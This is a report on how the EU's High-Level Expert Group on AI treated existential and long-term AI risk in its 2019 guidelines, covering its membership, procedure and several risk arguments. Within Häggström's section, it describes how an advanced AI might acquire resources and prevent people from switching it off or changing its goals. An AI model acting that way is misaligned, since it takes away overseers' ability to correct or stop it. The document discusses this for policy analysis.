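# Existential risk in the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018 to 2020

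## The expert group and the risks at issue

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was a panel of 52 experts that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive body, on artificial intelligence (AI) from June 2018 to July 2020. Its best-known product is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, which supplied much of the vocabulary for the Commission's later work on AI law. Its members included the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *EU Ethics Guidelines published*, 2019).

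### Why the Commission wanted a group, and whom it chose

The group was part of a larger plan. The European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, had invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI, and the Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with a strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group from inside the Commission, describes the strategy in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written soon after the guidelines came out. According to Smuha, the Commission wanted to boost investment in AI, prepare for socio-economic changes, and ensure an adequate ethical and legal framework.

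Officials explained what they meant by these aims at the group's first meeting, on 27 June 2018. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), Khalil Rouhana, a deputy director-general, told members that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in increasing investment, and gave a goal of €20 billion a year after 2020. He discussed jobs in terms of keeping talent in Europe and retraining workers, and ethics and law in terms of fundamental rights, European values and fair treatment of citizens. His outline did not address AI getting out of control, but in the discussion that followed, members strongly expressed a need to keep AI under human control.

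The Commission had opened applications on 9 March 2018, some weeks before it published the strategy. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* gave the group three tasks. The group was to advise on "mid to long-term challenges and opportunities", propose ethics guidelines, and help the Commission consult a wider public. The guidelines were to cover issues "such as" fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work, democracy and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Safety is the only issue listed with an obvious link to catastrophe, though "such as" left room for others. "Long-term" seems to have meant years rather than decades, since the timetable for the advisory task mentions input for "post-2020 activities".

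The Commission called for up to 30 members. Nearly 500 applied, and on 14 June 2018 it named 52 (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). Some members sat in a personal capacity and had to act independently, while others represented an organisation or a shared interest. They received only travel and subsistence costs. The Commission sought expertise in fields ranging from law and consumer protection to neuroscience and the arts, but its list did not include the study of catastrophic risk. Smuha adds that the 52 came from 28 countries and that 44% were women.

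The Commission's membership page, which survives in a blog copy under the title *europa.eu AI* (2018), gives each member's affiliation. Sorted by those affiliations, the group breaks down as follows:

| Sector | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and business associations | 23 | Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch, BMW, DIGITALEUROPE |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 18 | Oxford, Inria, Fraunhofer, TU Delft |
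| Civil society, including consumers and trade unions | 7 | Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, BEUC, ETUC |
| Public bodies | 4 | EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, Agency for Digital Italy |

A few of these placements are judgement calls, such as those of a "machine learning expert", a solicitor and an independent data ethics adviser. Tallinn counts as industry because the page describes him only as an engineer of Skype and Kazaa and does not mention his centre. Moving one or two people into or out of industry would still leave it the largest bloc, but short of the 27 of 52 votes needed for a majority.

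Whether that bloc was too large was disputed. An article in EUobserver reported that Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher in the group, and many other advisers had extensive funding ties to large technology companies, and raised the question of whether business had outsize influence on EU policy. Floridi disclosed in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* (2019) that Google Europe had funded some of his research, alongside the EU and UK public funders. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the internal market, defended the mix in a 2022 reply to a parliamentary question, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*. He argued that the group's two main tasks went well beyond ethics, and that the group needed enough companies to cover different types, sizes and sectors. By his figures, the final group had 50 members, with 23 from industry,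 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities. Members who left were replaced from a reserve list, so the proportions barely changed.

### How the group worked

Rouhana chaired the opening of the first meeting, then announced that Pekka Ala-Pietilä would take over. Ala-Pietilä was a group member who chaired the boards of the packaging company Huhtamaki and the media company Sanoma. The members split into two working groups, one for the ethics guidelines and one for the policy and investment recommendations, but the whole group had to adopt whatever either produced.

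The Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, DG CONNECT, convened the meetings, acted as secretariat and appointed the chairs of the two working groups. Its officials also drafted the minutes for the chair to approve. Members did the writing, serving as rapporteurs for particular topics. According to slides from the October 2018 meeting in Helsinki (High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018), members sent in text for the recommendations by a deadline, and the chairs combined it into a first proposal. Coverage therefore depended partly on who volunteered. The same slides list a sub-group on citizen engagement with two rapporteurs and "only low interest shown by contributors".

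The Commission also set up the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join. It had about a thousand members by the first meeting and over 3,500 a year later. The expert group steered the forum and drew on it for comments. Participation in the early rounds was low. In a September 2018 post, *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*, Lucilla Sioli, the DG CONNECT director in charge of AI, counted 40 replies across five topics in one round. Observers from bodies such as the OECD and the World Bank could attend the expert group's meetings but could not vote.

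The group's decision rule matters for everything it later wrote on disputed subjects. Point 6 of the *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* provides for consensus "as far as possible". A simple majority would decide any vote, and members who voted against or abstained could have a summary of their reasons annexed to the text. So 27 members could in principle have outvoted the other 25.

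Smuha reports that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, that every member signed them, and that nobody used the right to write a dissenting opinion. The consensus covered the document as a whole, and its first page carries a warning that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. In practice, the need for consensus gave a determined minority some power over wording, since members could hold up the text if enough of them disliked a passage. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a member thought about any particular paragraph.

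The group's deliberations were confidential by default. It published minutes, but those of the first meeting do not name the members who spoke. One member asked how the group should handle the progress of AI over time. The Commission replied that both short and long time scales were important, then immediately called for policy on "sandboxes", settings in which companies could deploy and test AI. Officials warned members against making the ethical framework overambitious or theoretical.

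### What it published, and with what force

The Commission at first wanted draft guidelines in the summer of 2018, which was unrealistic because the group first met at the end of June. It moved the deadline to the end of the year, with a revised version due three months later. Smuha says the timetable drew heavy criticism, including from members. She compares it with that of another Commission expert group, on digital change in labour markets, which also had nine months but had nine experts instead of 52. Smuha's group met nine times in person before it adopted the guidelines. It ran out of time to test its practical checklist on real cases before release, as it had planned, so the Commission agreed to a pilot phase afterwards.

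The consultation on the December 2018 draft closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the notice that accompanies the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). After the two main texts were published, the Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, according to its summary of the group's work. The best dates for the group's last weeks come from DIGITALEUROPE (2020), the technology industry's trade association, whose director-general was a member of the group.

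| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2018 | Commission opens applications | European Commission |
| 25 April 2018 | Commission publishes its AI strategy | Smuha |
| 14 June 2018 | Commission appoints the 52 members | European Commission |
| 27 June 2018 | First meeting | European Commission |
| 18 December 2018 | Draft guidelines | Smuha |
| 1 February 2019 | Consultation on the draft closes | European Commission |
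| 8 April 2019 | Final guidelines | Smuha |
| 26 June 2019 | Policy and investment recommendations; pilot of the checklist starts | Smuha |
| 17 July 2020 | Final assessment list, the revised checklist | DIGITALEUROPE |
| 23 July 2020 | Report on applying the recommendations in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing; mandate ends | DIGITALEUROPE |

None of these texts had legal force. The Commission had stated in its call that they would not bind it to any follow-up, and Smuha notes that expert groups have no power to make binding rules. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) carries a notice that it is neither an official Commission document nor legally binding. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, subject to existing law.

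Some critics called the guidelines weak for this reason. Floridi answered that complying with the law is necessary but insufficient, and that ethical guidance can shape new legislation or stand in where there is none. The Commission did take up the group's work. On 8 April 2019, the day the guidelines came out, it published a Communication, a formal policy statement that all the commissioners must agree to, supporting the guidelines' seven requirements for AI systems. The Commission had around 700 active expert groups at the time, and by Smuha's account it rarely devotes a Communication to the work of one. It later described the requirements as guiding its next legislative steps. A subject that the guidelines left out, or reduced to a sentence, therefore lost a good route into EU law.

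### The risks

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A clear example is an engineered virus that killed everyone. The term also covers outcomes that people would survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship with surveillance so complete that nobody could ever overthrow it.

*Long-term risk* covers harms from AI systems that did not yet exist when the group was writing. Only some of these harms would be existential. In its draft, the group discussed "artificial moral agents", systems that reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them. A future care robot might, for example, use its own moral theory to decide which of two patients to help first. That could seriously wrong the patient left waiting without threatening humanity.

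*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks, unlike AI built for one domain, such as a song recommender. An AGI could pick songs, draft a contract and then learn to run a chemistry laboratory, without engineers rebuilding it for each job. Smuha's definition is stricter and requires a machine that can understand or learn *any* intellectual task a human can. The looser definition is enough for arguments about risk, since a system that could do everything except write poetry would raise much the same worries. In 2019, Smuha called AGI "currently non-existing" and noted wide dispute over whether anyone could create it, though several research labs were trying.

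*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which an AI system develops a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. How dangerous this would be depends heavily on its speed. If the first system took twelve months to build its successor, and each later one needed half as long as the one before, the total would be 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, which never passes 24 months. Any number of generations would fit into two years, and people would have less time to check each one. If every round instead took twice as long as the last, progress would soon become very slow. The arithmetic alone doesn't show which case is more likely.

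*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value. For example, a hospital might set a scheduling system the goal of shortening its waiting list, and the system might do so by rejecting the patients whose treatment takes longest, which nobody at the hospital wanted. This is a serious but ordinary failure, because the staff can notice the fault and switch the system off. The argument for existential risk requires a system that is general enough to act across many domains, has aims that diverge from human ones, and is strong enough to stop people from correcting it. Recursive self-improvement is one way a system might become that strong. A sceptic can dispute any of these steps.

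The severity of a risk is separate from its distance in time, though people often confuse the two. A large nuclear war could destroy civilisation next month, so it is a candidate for a near-term existential risk. AI that puts most lorry drivers out of work in 2050 is a distant risk and would be painful for the drivers, but societies recover from such things. People who expect AGI in ten years and people who expect it in sixty can agree about how bad a misaligned one would be.

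The Commission's mandate asked about "long-term challenges" and had no category for the most severe ones, so a member worried about extinction had to raise it under a heading that made it sound remote. This fits Smuha's account, in which members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but strongly disagreed about whether AGI counted as one at all.

This report covers what the expert group wrote about long-term and catastrophic risk, and why its guidelines and recommendations centred on the trustworthiness of AI systems already in use. Both questions are also relevant to how EU bodies handled such risk before the AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on AI.

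## Who raised long-term risk, and what each meant by it

Two members of the expert group, Jaan Tallinn and Thomas Metzinger, were already concerned with catastrophic or long-term AI risk when they joined. Three outsiders also tried to influence the text. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, worked with Metzinger on some wording. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, researchers at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, replied to the public consultation. The five worried about quite different harms, and Metzinger cared most about a case in which the victims would not be human.

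### Tallinn: the end of humanity

Tallinn helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype. According to *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, he later invested in the AI company DeepMind and was one of its directors. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and gives money to other existential-risk organisations.

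The notes for Manifold, a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, describe Tallinn as using his wealth to reduce existential risks from AGI. That is existential risk in the strict sense. The notes also list early investments in DeepMind and Anthropic, so he has funded companies that build advanced AI as well as organisations that warn about it. (The Anthropic investment came after the expert group had finished, since the company dates from 2021.)

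Descriptions of the group's members in 2018 gave little sign of Jaan Tallinn's interest in extinction risk. The Commission's page, as copied in *europa.eu AI*, mentions only Skype and Kazaa in his entry. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* added that he was an early investor in DeepMind. His own centre, CSER, presented him as its co-founder when the guidelines came out. Tallinn may have chosen the Commission's short description himself, so it is not evidence that the Commission wanted to play down his interest in extinction.

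The records show very little of what Jaan Tallinn did in the group. He was one of 44 members at the first meeting, where the European Commission's minutes misspell his name as "Tallin". According to the minutes, members called for limits on certain uses of AI, such as military systems, and wanted the ethical and legal rules to address long-term as well as short-term consequences. These points would fit his views, but the minutes do not name the speakers, and any other member could have made them. Members also discussed separate criteria for academics and industry, so that the rules would not over-restrict advanced research.

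Tallinn's working group is also unknown. The minutes describe the split into two working groups but do not list who joined which. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the slides for the October session in Helsinki, lists twelve sub-groups and the first names of their 21 rapporteurs. Tallinn and 30 other members were not among them. In Brussels a month later, the Commission used another set of slides, also titled *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), to ask everyone to join the core writing teams of two sub-groups. If Tallinn did so, he helped to write two sections, but the slides do not show which.

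The record of the workshop that the group held between those first two meetings has the same problem. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) attributes opinions to "some experts" without naming them. The workshop's five themes were trusted AI, transparency and accountability, industry uptake, use cases, and infrastructure, and none was long-term risk. Some participants argued that AI "is but a tool", and some said that learning systems make no fundamental difference because they only optimise parameters. Tallinn's concern starts from the opposite view, that a sufficiently general system might stop being a tool in any useful sense. The report does not show whether anyone at the workshop argued this.

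Later biographies also give little detail about Jaan Tallinn's role in the group. *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), lists the group among his past roles but doesn't describe what he did there. Tallinn attended and signed the final text along with everyone else, but the Commission's publications don't show whether he argued about AGI at every meeting or hardly spoke.

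### Metzinger: machines that suffer

Metzinger stated his views much more clearly, most fully in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, a chapter he expanded from a lecture at the European Parliament on 19 October 2017. The expanded text was written after the expert group's work, so it includes some hindsight. But the concern itself predates the group. Häggström's summary of the Parliament version, from March 2018, mentions the possibility of machines that can suffer.

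His argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence and consciousness are different things, and research could produce conscious machines, on purpose or by accident. Metzinger calls artificial consciousness "synthetic phenomenology".
2. A conscious machine could have bad experiences. He defines these as any conscious experience that a system would avoid if it had a choice.
3. Conscious systems could multiply rapidly, so a small amount of suffering could become a vast amount. He calls this a "suffering explosion".
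4. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware. Nobody can therefore calculate the risk.
5. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this magnitude.

He calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He does not explain in the chapter why he chose that year.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a warehouse robot with an internal signal that discourages mistakes and happens to feel like pain. The company can't detect the pain, so it copies the software into every robot it sells. If the number of copies doubled each month, one copy would become more than a billion in two and a half years. Nobody in the company would have been cruel, and customers might be delighted with the product.

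The first step of the argument is the most factually uncertain. If consciousness depends on biology, no ordinary computer will ever suffer, and the rest does not apply. But Metzinger only needs to show that conscious machines are a real possibility, not that they are likely. He points out that some researchers are trying to make them, citing Ryota Kanai's article *We Need Conscious Robots* among others.

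He later made the second step more precise. In a 2021 article on artificial suffering, he argued that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states with negative value that become part of that model, and cannot recognise the model as a model. Engineers could remove the risk by reliably blocking any one of these conditions, so in principle there is an alternative to a permanent ban. This would be hard, because they would need to know which designs meet which conditions, and the ignorance described in step four still applies.

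The argument depends mainly on the move from step four to step five. If nobody can calculate the risk, it could be large, but it could also be zero, and nobody can calculate what the world would lose by stopping the research either. Metzinger answers this at the end of the chapter with two principles borrowed from a paper by the Effective Altruism Foundation. The first is that expensive precautions can be worth their cost even against unlikely dangers if the stakes are high enough. The second is that people should not be too confident in their own opinions where experts disagree.

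This is a reasonable case for caution but a weaker one for a ban. Taken strictly, a rule against all large incalculable risks would prohibit a lot of other research too. Someone who expected conscious machines to lead good lives would also count a delay as a loss. Metzinger wants the EU to ban research that risks creating conscious machines, but he also wants it to fund research on consciousness, self-awareness and suffering, including computational models of them. A better understanding of how suffering arises would make it easier for someone to build machines that suffer.

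His worry is easy to confuse with extinction risk, because both involve advanced AI and enormous stakes. They differ on almost every practical point:

| | Extinction through misaligned AGI | Suffering explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Humans | The machines |
| What the AI must be like | Very capable, and strong enough to resist correction | Conscious and able to have bad experiences, but possibly quite weak |
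| Does it need to be conscious? | No | Yes |
| Would successful alignment prevent it? | Yes | Not necessarily, since an obedient system could still suffer |
| Could humanity prosper meanwhile? | No | Yes |

A suffering explosion is not an existential risk by the usual definition, unless the moral damage counts as a loss of humanity's prospects. A safety test that only checked whether a system harms people, or whether operators can switch it off, would also miss the problem.

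Metzinger notes that possible future conscious machines have no legal status and that no ethics committee represents their interests. The expert group had members representing consumers, trade unions and blind people, all existing groups with organisations that could apply for a seat. Machines that might suffer in the future had no such organisation and depended on a philosopher who happened to care about them.

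Metzinger also saw other dangers. He gives two separate examples of research that scientists might have to give up altogether: artificial consciousness, and work that could lead to an explosive evolution of self-optimising systems "not reliably aligned with human values". The second is close to Tallinn's concern. He compares both with research on making dangerous influenza strains more transmissible, which scientists voluntarily paused. He also wants the EU to ban research on offensive autonomous weapons on its territory, because machine decisions alone could escalate a conflict between two armies with such weapons faster than people could intervene.

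He considers the arms race the most urgent of these dangers, while the horizon for artificial consciousness is "probably still quite distant". He thinks political institutions are systematically blind to these more distant risks and tend to dismiss them as science fiction. He considers the ban on creating conscious machines one of his least realistic recommendations.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were the rapporteurs for the expert group's sub-group on red lines, the things that nobody should ever do with AI. Metzinger's proposal on artificial consciousness was to prohibit a type of research, so it fit naturally in that sub-group, but the slides do not record whether he proposed it there. He later protested publicly that long-term risks in general, among other things, had been dropped, and he did not single out conscious machines.

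### Häggström: the text that the group did not use

Häggström was not a member of the group, but he commented on the draft guidelines on his blog in January 2019 and returned to them the day after the final version appeared. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) reports that he and Metzinger "collaborated a bit" on text for the guidelines towards the end of the group's work. He adds that the effort was unsuccessful in terms of what the final version contained, and that he shares Metzinger's disappointment.

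He does not give the text's subject or length, or say who turned it down. Long-term risk is a good guess, because both men had published on it and Metzinger complained that the group had removed it. But Metzinger also complained about concrete applications and case studies, and the text could have dealt with those. The whole group may have discussed and rejected it, or an editor may have left it out during the last weeks, when members were short of time.

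Häggström's post is still useful because it is a first-hand account published within a day of the final guidelines. It shows that at least one member was trying to add or change text late in the process and went outside the group for help. It is weak evidence for anything more specific, and "collaborated a bit" doesn't suggest a major campaign.

In his chapter for the same Parliament publication as Metzinger's, Häggström set out arguments that the wrong kind of AI breakthrough could be an existential risk. In a March 2018 blog post, he refers to what he calls Omohundro-Bostrom theory, after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The theory separates final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve other goals.

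The argument is that very different final goals lead to similar instrumental ones. A system built to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers, fewer if somebody gave it a new goal, and none if somebody switched it off. So it has reason to acquire resources and prevent people from interfering, even though nobody gave it those aims and it is not hostile to anyone. This would hardly matter in a weak system, but in one far more capable than people, the result could be catastrophic unless its final goal closely matched human values.

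Critics can object that real AI systems may not pursue fixed goals in this single-minded way, or that nobody will build one so much more capable than people. Häggström does not claim the matter is settled. He notes that surveys show AI experts are highly divided, and he names Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan as leading researchers who take the danger seriously. He also thinks some reasons for concern do not depend on superintelligence, such as the difficulty of keeping autonomous weapons away from terrorists.

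Häggström is closer to Metzinger on suffering than one might expect of someone who writes about extinction. In a Swedish post from November 2017, he describes sharing a taxi in Brussels with Metzinger and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They discussed whether consciousness is a good thing or mostly brings suffering. Häggström suggested that evolution might have led people to believe life is worth living whether or not it is. Pinker replied that it seems impossible to be mistaken about whether one is suffering, and Metzinger had begun to defend Häggström's reasoning when the ride ended.

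In the same post, Häggström writes that people who study existential risk easily assume extinction is the worst outcome. He says there may be reason to question this, because humanity could colonise space and fill the universe with astronomical amounts of severe suffering. He was introducing a reading list and said he did not necessarily endorse the works on it, but the passage shows that he understood Metzinger's risk as distinct from extinction and possibly worse.

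### Avin and Belfield: malicious use within five years

Avin and Belfield, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sent the group a practical paper on security rather than a comment about extinction. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft*, they welcome the draft as an important and concrete step forward, then discuss two of its requirements for trustworthy AI, robustness and safety.

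Avin and Belfield call a system robust if it is secure and can cope with errors, and safe if it does not harm users, resources or the environment. A system can have one quality without the other. A medical device may resist every hacker and still give patients the wrong dose, and a harmless toy may be easy to hack. They compare AI to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it was reliable, resilient to attack and safe for those who use it. They argue that the two requirements differ from all the others and work best on their own. The group followed this advice in part. As CSER's announcement shows, the final list keeps the two apart from the other requirements but combines them as "technical robustness and safety".

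The rest of the submission lists 15 methods that the draft did not mention. Avin and Belfield took most of them from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report they wrote with 24 other experts. The report covers how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might misuse AI over the following five years, and how to stop them. The risk is therefore people deliberately misusing AI that already existed or soon would, and it doesn't depend on AGI, consciousness or a system with aims of its own.

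Several of the methods are ordinary good practice for security engineers. One is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program will behave as its designers intend. Researchers had already done this for a compiler and for the core of an operating system. Under central access licensing, customers use an AI service without holding the underlying system, so the provider can limit how fast they use it or cut off abusers. Avin and Belfield also suggest that companies share some sensitive research only with trusted parties, as they already do with information about cyberattacks.

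Other methods could also matter for more extreme risks. The links in the last column of this table are fairly direct, though Avin and Belfield do not make them.

| Method | How it works | Possible use against a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Security experts attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses | Finding dangerous behaviour before release |
| Pre-publication risk assessment | Developers consider what would happen if a capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish | Slowing the spread of a dangerous technique |
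| Monitoring of inputs | Authorities track hardware, talent, code and data | Revealing who is building an unusually powerful system |
| Whistleblowing measures | The law protects employees who report concerns to outsiders | Exposing a safety problem that a company has hidden |
| Forecasting | Researchers predict how AI will improve cyberattacks and track AI progress generally | Giving earlier warning of AGI |

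Monitoring is the most ambitious of these. Avin and Belfield compare it with the existing regimes for fissile material and chemical plants, which governments set up because both could do enormous damage in the wrong hands. They write only that monitoring might be feasible and appropriate under certain circumstances. Their caution is reasonable, because fissile material is scarce and has few uses, while code and skilled people are widespread and mostly do harmless work. Specialised chips are probably the easiest of the four to track.

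The last item on their list is about how people talk about AI. They want "nuanced narratives" and criticise two existing ones, the "robot apocalypse" and the "automation boon", for obvious shortcomings. They suggest that "dual-use", a term for technology with both peaceful and harmful applications, might be more productive. Criticising the "robot apocalypse" trope does not amount to denying that AI could cause human extinction, but it is the nearest they come to the subject. They do not comment on the draft's paragraph about longer-term concerns, and do not explain why.

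The best-supported explanation is that Avin and Belfield were responding to the draft's invitation to suggest further technical and non-technical methods. They quote the invitation and organise their list by the same two categories. This can't be the whole reason, because they were willing to go beyond the invitation when they cared about something else in the draft, as in their remarks on robustness and safety.

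Convenience probably played a part as well. The consultation lasted about six weeks, over Christmas, and they had a finished report to draw on. They say most of the methods come from that report. Its five-year limit ruled out distant systems, so reusing its material would have produced a submission without AGI.

They may instead have avoided mentioning extinction so that officials would take them seriously, but the two points that fit this explanation don't show that they meant to hold anything back. They dislike the apocalypse trope, but their criticism applies equally to people who are too optimistic about AI. They also quote the EU's own Coordinated Plan on AI, published in December 2018, on the need to address malicious use, but quoting a government's own policy is a normal way to persuade it.

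They may also have believed that near-term measures were the best way to reduce long-term risk. That would explain their list, since many of the methods on it could serve both purposes, but they don't claim it. Or they may have believed that Tallinn could deal with the longer-term paragraph from inside the group. The only evidence for this is that he co-founded their centre, and their submission doesn't mention him. Or perhaps they had no objection to the paragraph as it stood.

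Avin and Belfield also posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers work on existential risk. They didn't add a note about extinction or AGI, though that audience would have welcomed one. This counts slightly against the idea that they were only being careful in front of officials, though officials could read the forum too. Their submission was one of more than 500 comments on the draft, so it is a poor guide to what other researchers in the field told the group.

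## What trustworthy AI covers and where it stops

The expert group judged AI systems by one standard, which it called *trustworthy AI*. The group could address a risk in its guidelines either through that standard or in a separate list of critical concerns, which included the draft's paragraph on AGI. Including a risk in the standard mattered more, because the group based its requirements for developers and its practical checklist on the standard.

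### The definition

In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI gave trustworthy AI two components. The first, which the group called "ethical purpose", was that people should develop, deploy and use AI in a way that respects fundamental rights, existing regulation, and core principles and values. The second was that the technology should be robust and reliable, since well-meaning people can cause harm with a system they have not mastered.

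Numerous commenters thought that the draft mixed up law and ethics. Because "ethical purpose" covered both, a company could get the impression that obeying the law was one more voluntary principle. According to Smuha, the group asked a small legal task force to go through the text, and it separated the two. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the three components of the final version:

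1. Trustworthy AI is lawful, meaning that it respects all applicable laws and regulations.
2. It is ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values.
3. It is robust, both technically and in its social environment.

Trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. A betting app could follow gambling law and never crash, yet learn to message people when they are least able to resist. It would be lawful and robust but not ethical.

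The definition of AI also limits what the standard can cover. The draft's glossary describes AI as systems "designed by humans" that pursue a goal somebody has given them. This fits the first generation of a recursively self-improving system, but each generation would then design the next. The group probably didn't mean to exclude these later systems, and a lawyer could argue that people had designed them indirectly. But the wording suggests that the group was thinking of a tool with a human designer and a set task.

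### From rights to principles

The group wanted to reason from EU law down to questions an engineer could answer. It started with fundamental rights, used them to support a few ethical principles, and derived requirements from those principles. Its example starts with the right to human dignity. If every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To choose freely, they need enough information to agree or refuse, so developers should obtain informed consent.

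Smuha calls the choice of fundamental rights an important step towards common ground in a divided group. The group also argued that rights with decades of settled application would reduce regulatory uncertainty for investors and innovators. It picked out five families of rights as especially relevant to AI:

- human dignity
- individual freedom
- democracy, justice and the rule of law
- equality, non-discrimination and solidarity
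- citizens' rights in dealing with public authorities, such as access to documents

The group started from the rights of human beings, which did not rule out extinction as a subject. The EU's Charter guarantees a right to life, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would violate that right. But this starting point gave no basis for duties towards anything other than humans, including Metzinger's suffering machines, and the group wrote that the human being has "a unique status of primacy".

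The group relied for its principles on AI4People, a project of the European institute Atomium-EISMD whose scientific committee Floridi chaired. The project published its results in November 2018, about three weeks before the draft guidelines. Four of its 13 authors were members of the expert group: Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi.

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six existing sets of principles, 47 principles in total, and sorted them under the four traditional principles of medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. It added a fifth, explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

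One of the six sets was the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 from a January 2017 conference held under the auspices of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. It was the most explicit of the six about advanced AI, calling for caution about assuming upper limits on what future AI can do, strict control of recursive self-improvement, and planning against catastrophic and existential risks.

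The AI4People team included these items at the start. In a footnote, Floridi and his co-authors explain that they omitted only Asilomar's five "research issues", because these concerned the practicalities of AI development. They kept the other 18, including everything under the heading "longer-term issues", so Asilomar supplied 18 of the 47 principles, more than any other set.

Existential risk dropped out when Floridi and colleagues summarised 47 principles as five. Under non-maleficence, they cite the Asilomar warnings about an AI arms race and recursive self-improvement and put "capability caution" in the heading, but they do not mention existential risk. They conclude that the point is to prevent harm, whether it comes from people's intentions or from unpredicted machine behaviour, and that their five principles capture the meaning of all 47.

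The principle "do no harm" covers extinction, because anyone who does no harm does not cause extinction. But a general principle can be much less useful than a specific warning, because people who try to follow it may not know which actions are dangerous. A laboratory could use a warning about recursive self-improvement to identify projects that need special care, which it could not do with "do no harm" alone.

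The project also made 20 recommendations. None mentions advanced or self-improving systems, but two might have been useful for them. One proposed an EU oversight agency similar to the European Medicines Agency, with monitoring after release, and the other proposed a European observatory to watch developments in AI.

The expert group then adopted the five principles in its draft and listed Asilomar in a footnote as one of their sources. The draft's explanation of non-maleficence covers physical, psychological, financial and social harm, but its examples are discrimination, manipulation, ideological polarisation and damage to the environment. The draft left out the references to capability caution and recursive self-improvement.

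Its explanation of autonomy begins more promisingly, with "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems", a phrase that could cover the central fear about misaligned AGI. The group then interpreted this freedom mainly as the right of consumers and users to know when they are dealing with AI and to opt out or withdraw, but nobody could opt out of a system that had escaped human control.

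By December 2018 no principle mentioned the Asilomar items. One of them, recursive self-improvement, reappeared in the paragraph on longer-term concerns, but only as a topic to keep in mind.

The *AI Principles* of Smart Dubai, a city government programme, show that a short official document could name these dangers. The document calls for governance models for AGI and superintelligence, for planning against long-term risks, and for developers to disclose recursively self-improving AI and control it tightly. But Smart Dubai needed only a sentence for each. The expert group had promised practical instructions as well as principles, and it would have been much harder to write a checklist for a technology that did not exist.

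### From ten requirements to seven

The draft listed ten requirements alphabetically to show that they were equally important. The group said it had derived them from the rights, principles and values, but did not show which requirement came from which principle. The final version has seven requirements and four principles. It dropped beneficence as a principle, which Smuha names alongside AGI as one of the points the members argued about most. The other principles became respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

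Most of the reduction from ten requirements to seven came from merging. This table pairs the requirements by name and content, and its last column uses Smuha's list of what each includes.

| Final requirement | Draft requirements with the same content | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight |
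| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | Resilience to attack, fall-back plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance | Quality and integrity of data, access to data |
| Transparency | Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation |
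| Societal and environmental well-being | No direct counterpart, though safety covered harm to the environment | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy |
| Accountability | Accountability | Audits, reporting of negative impact, trade-offs, redress |

The new requirement, societal and environmental well-being, was the best place to include catastrophic risk, since it covers effects beyond the people a system deals with directly. The group used it for the environment, social effects and democracy, none of which had been a separate requirement in the draft.

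### Three systems and seven requirements

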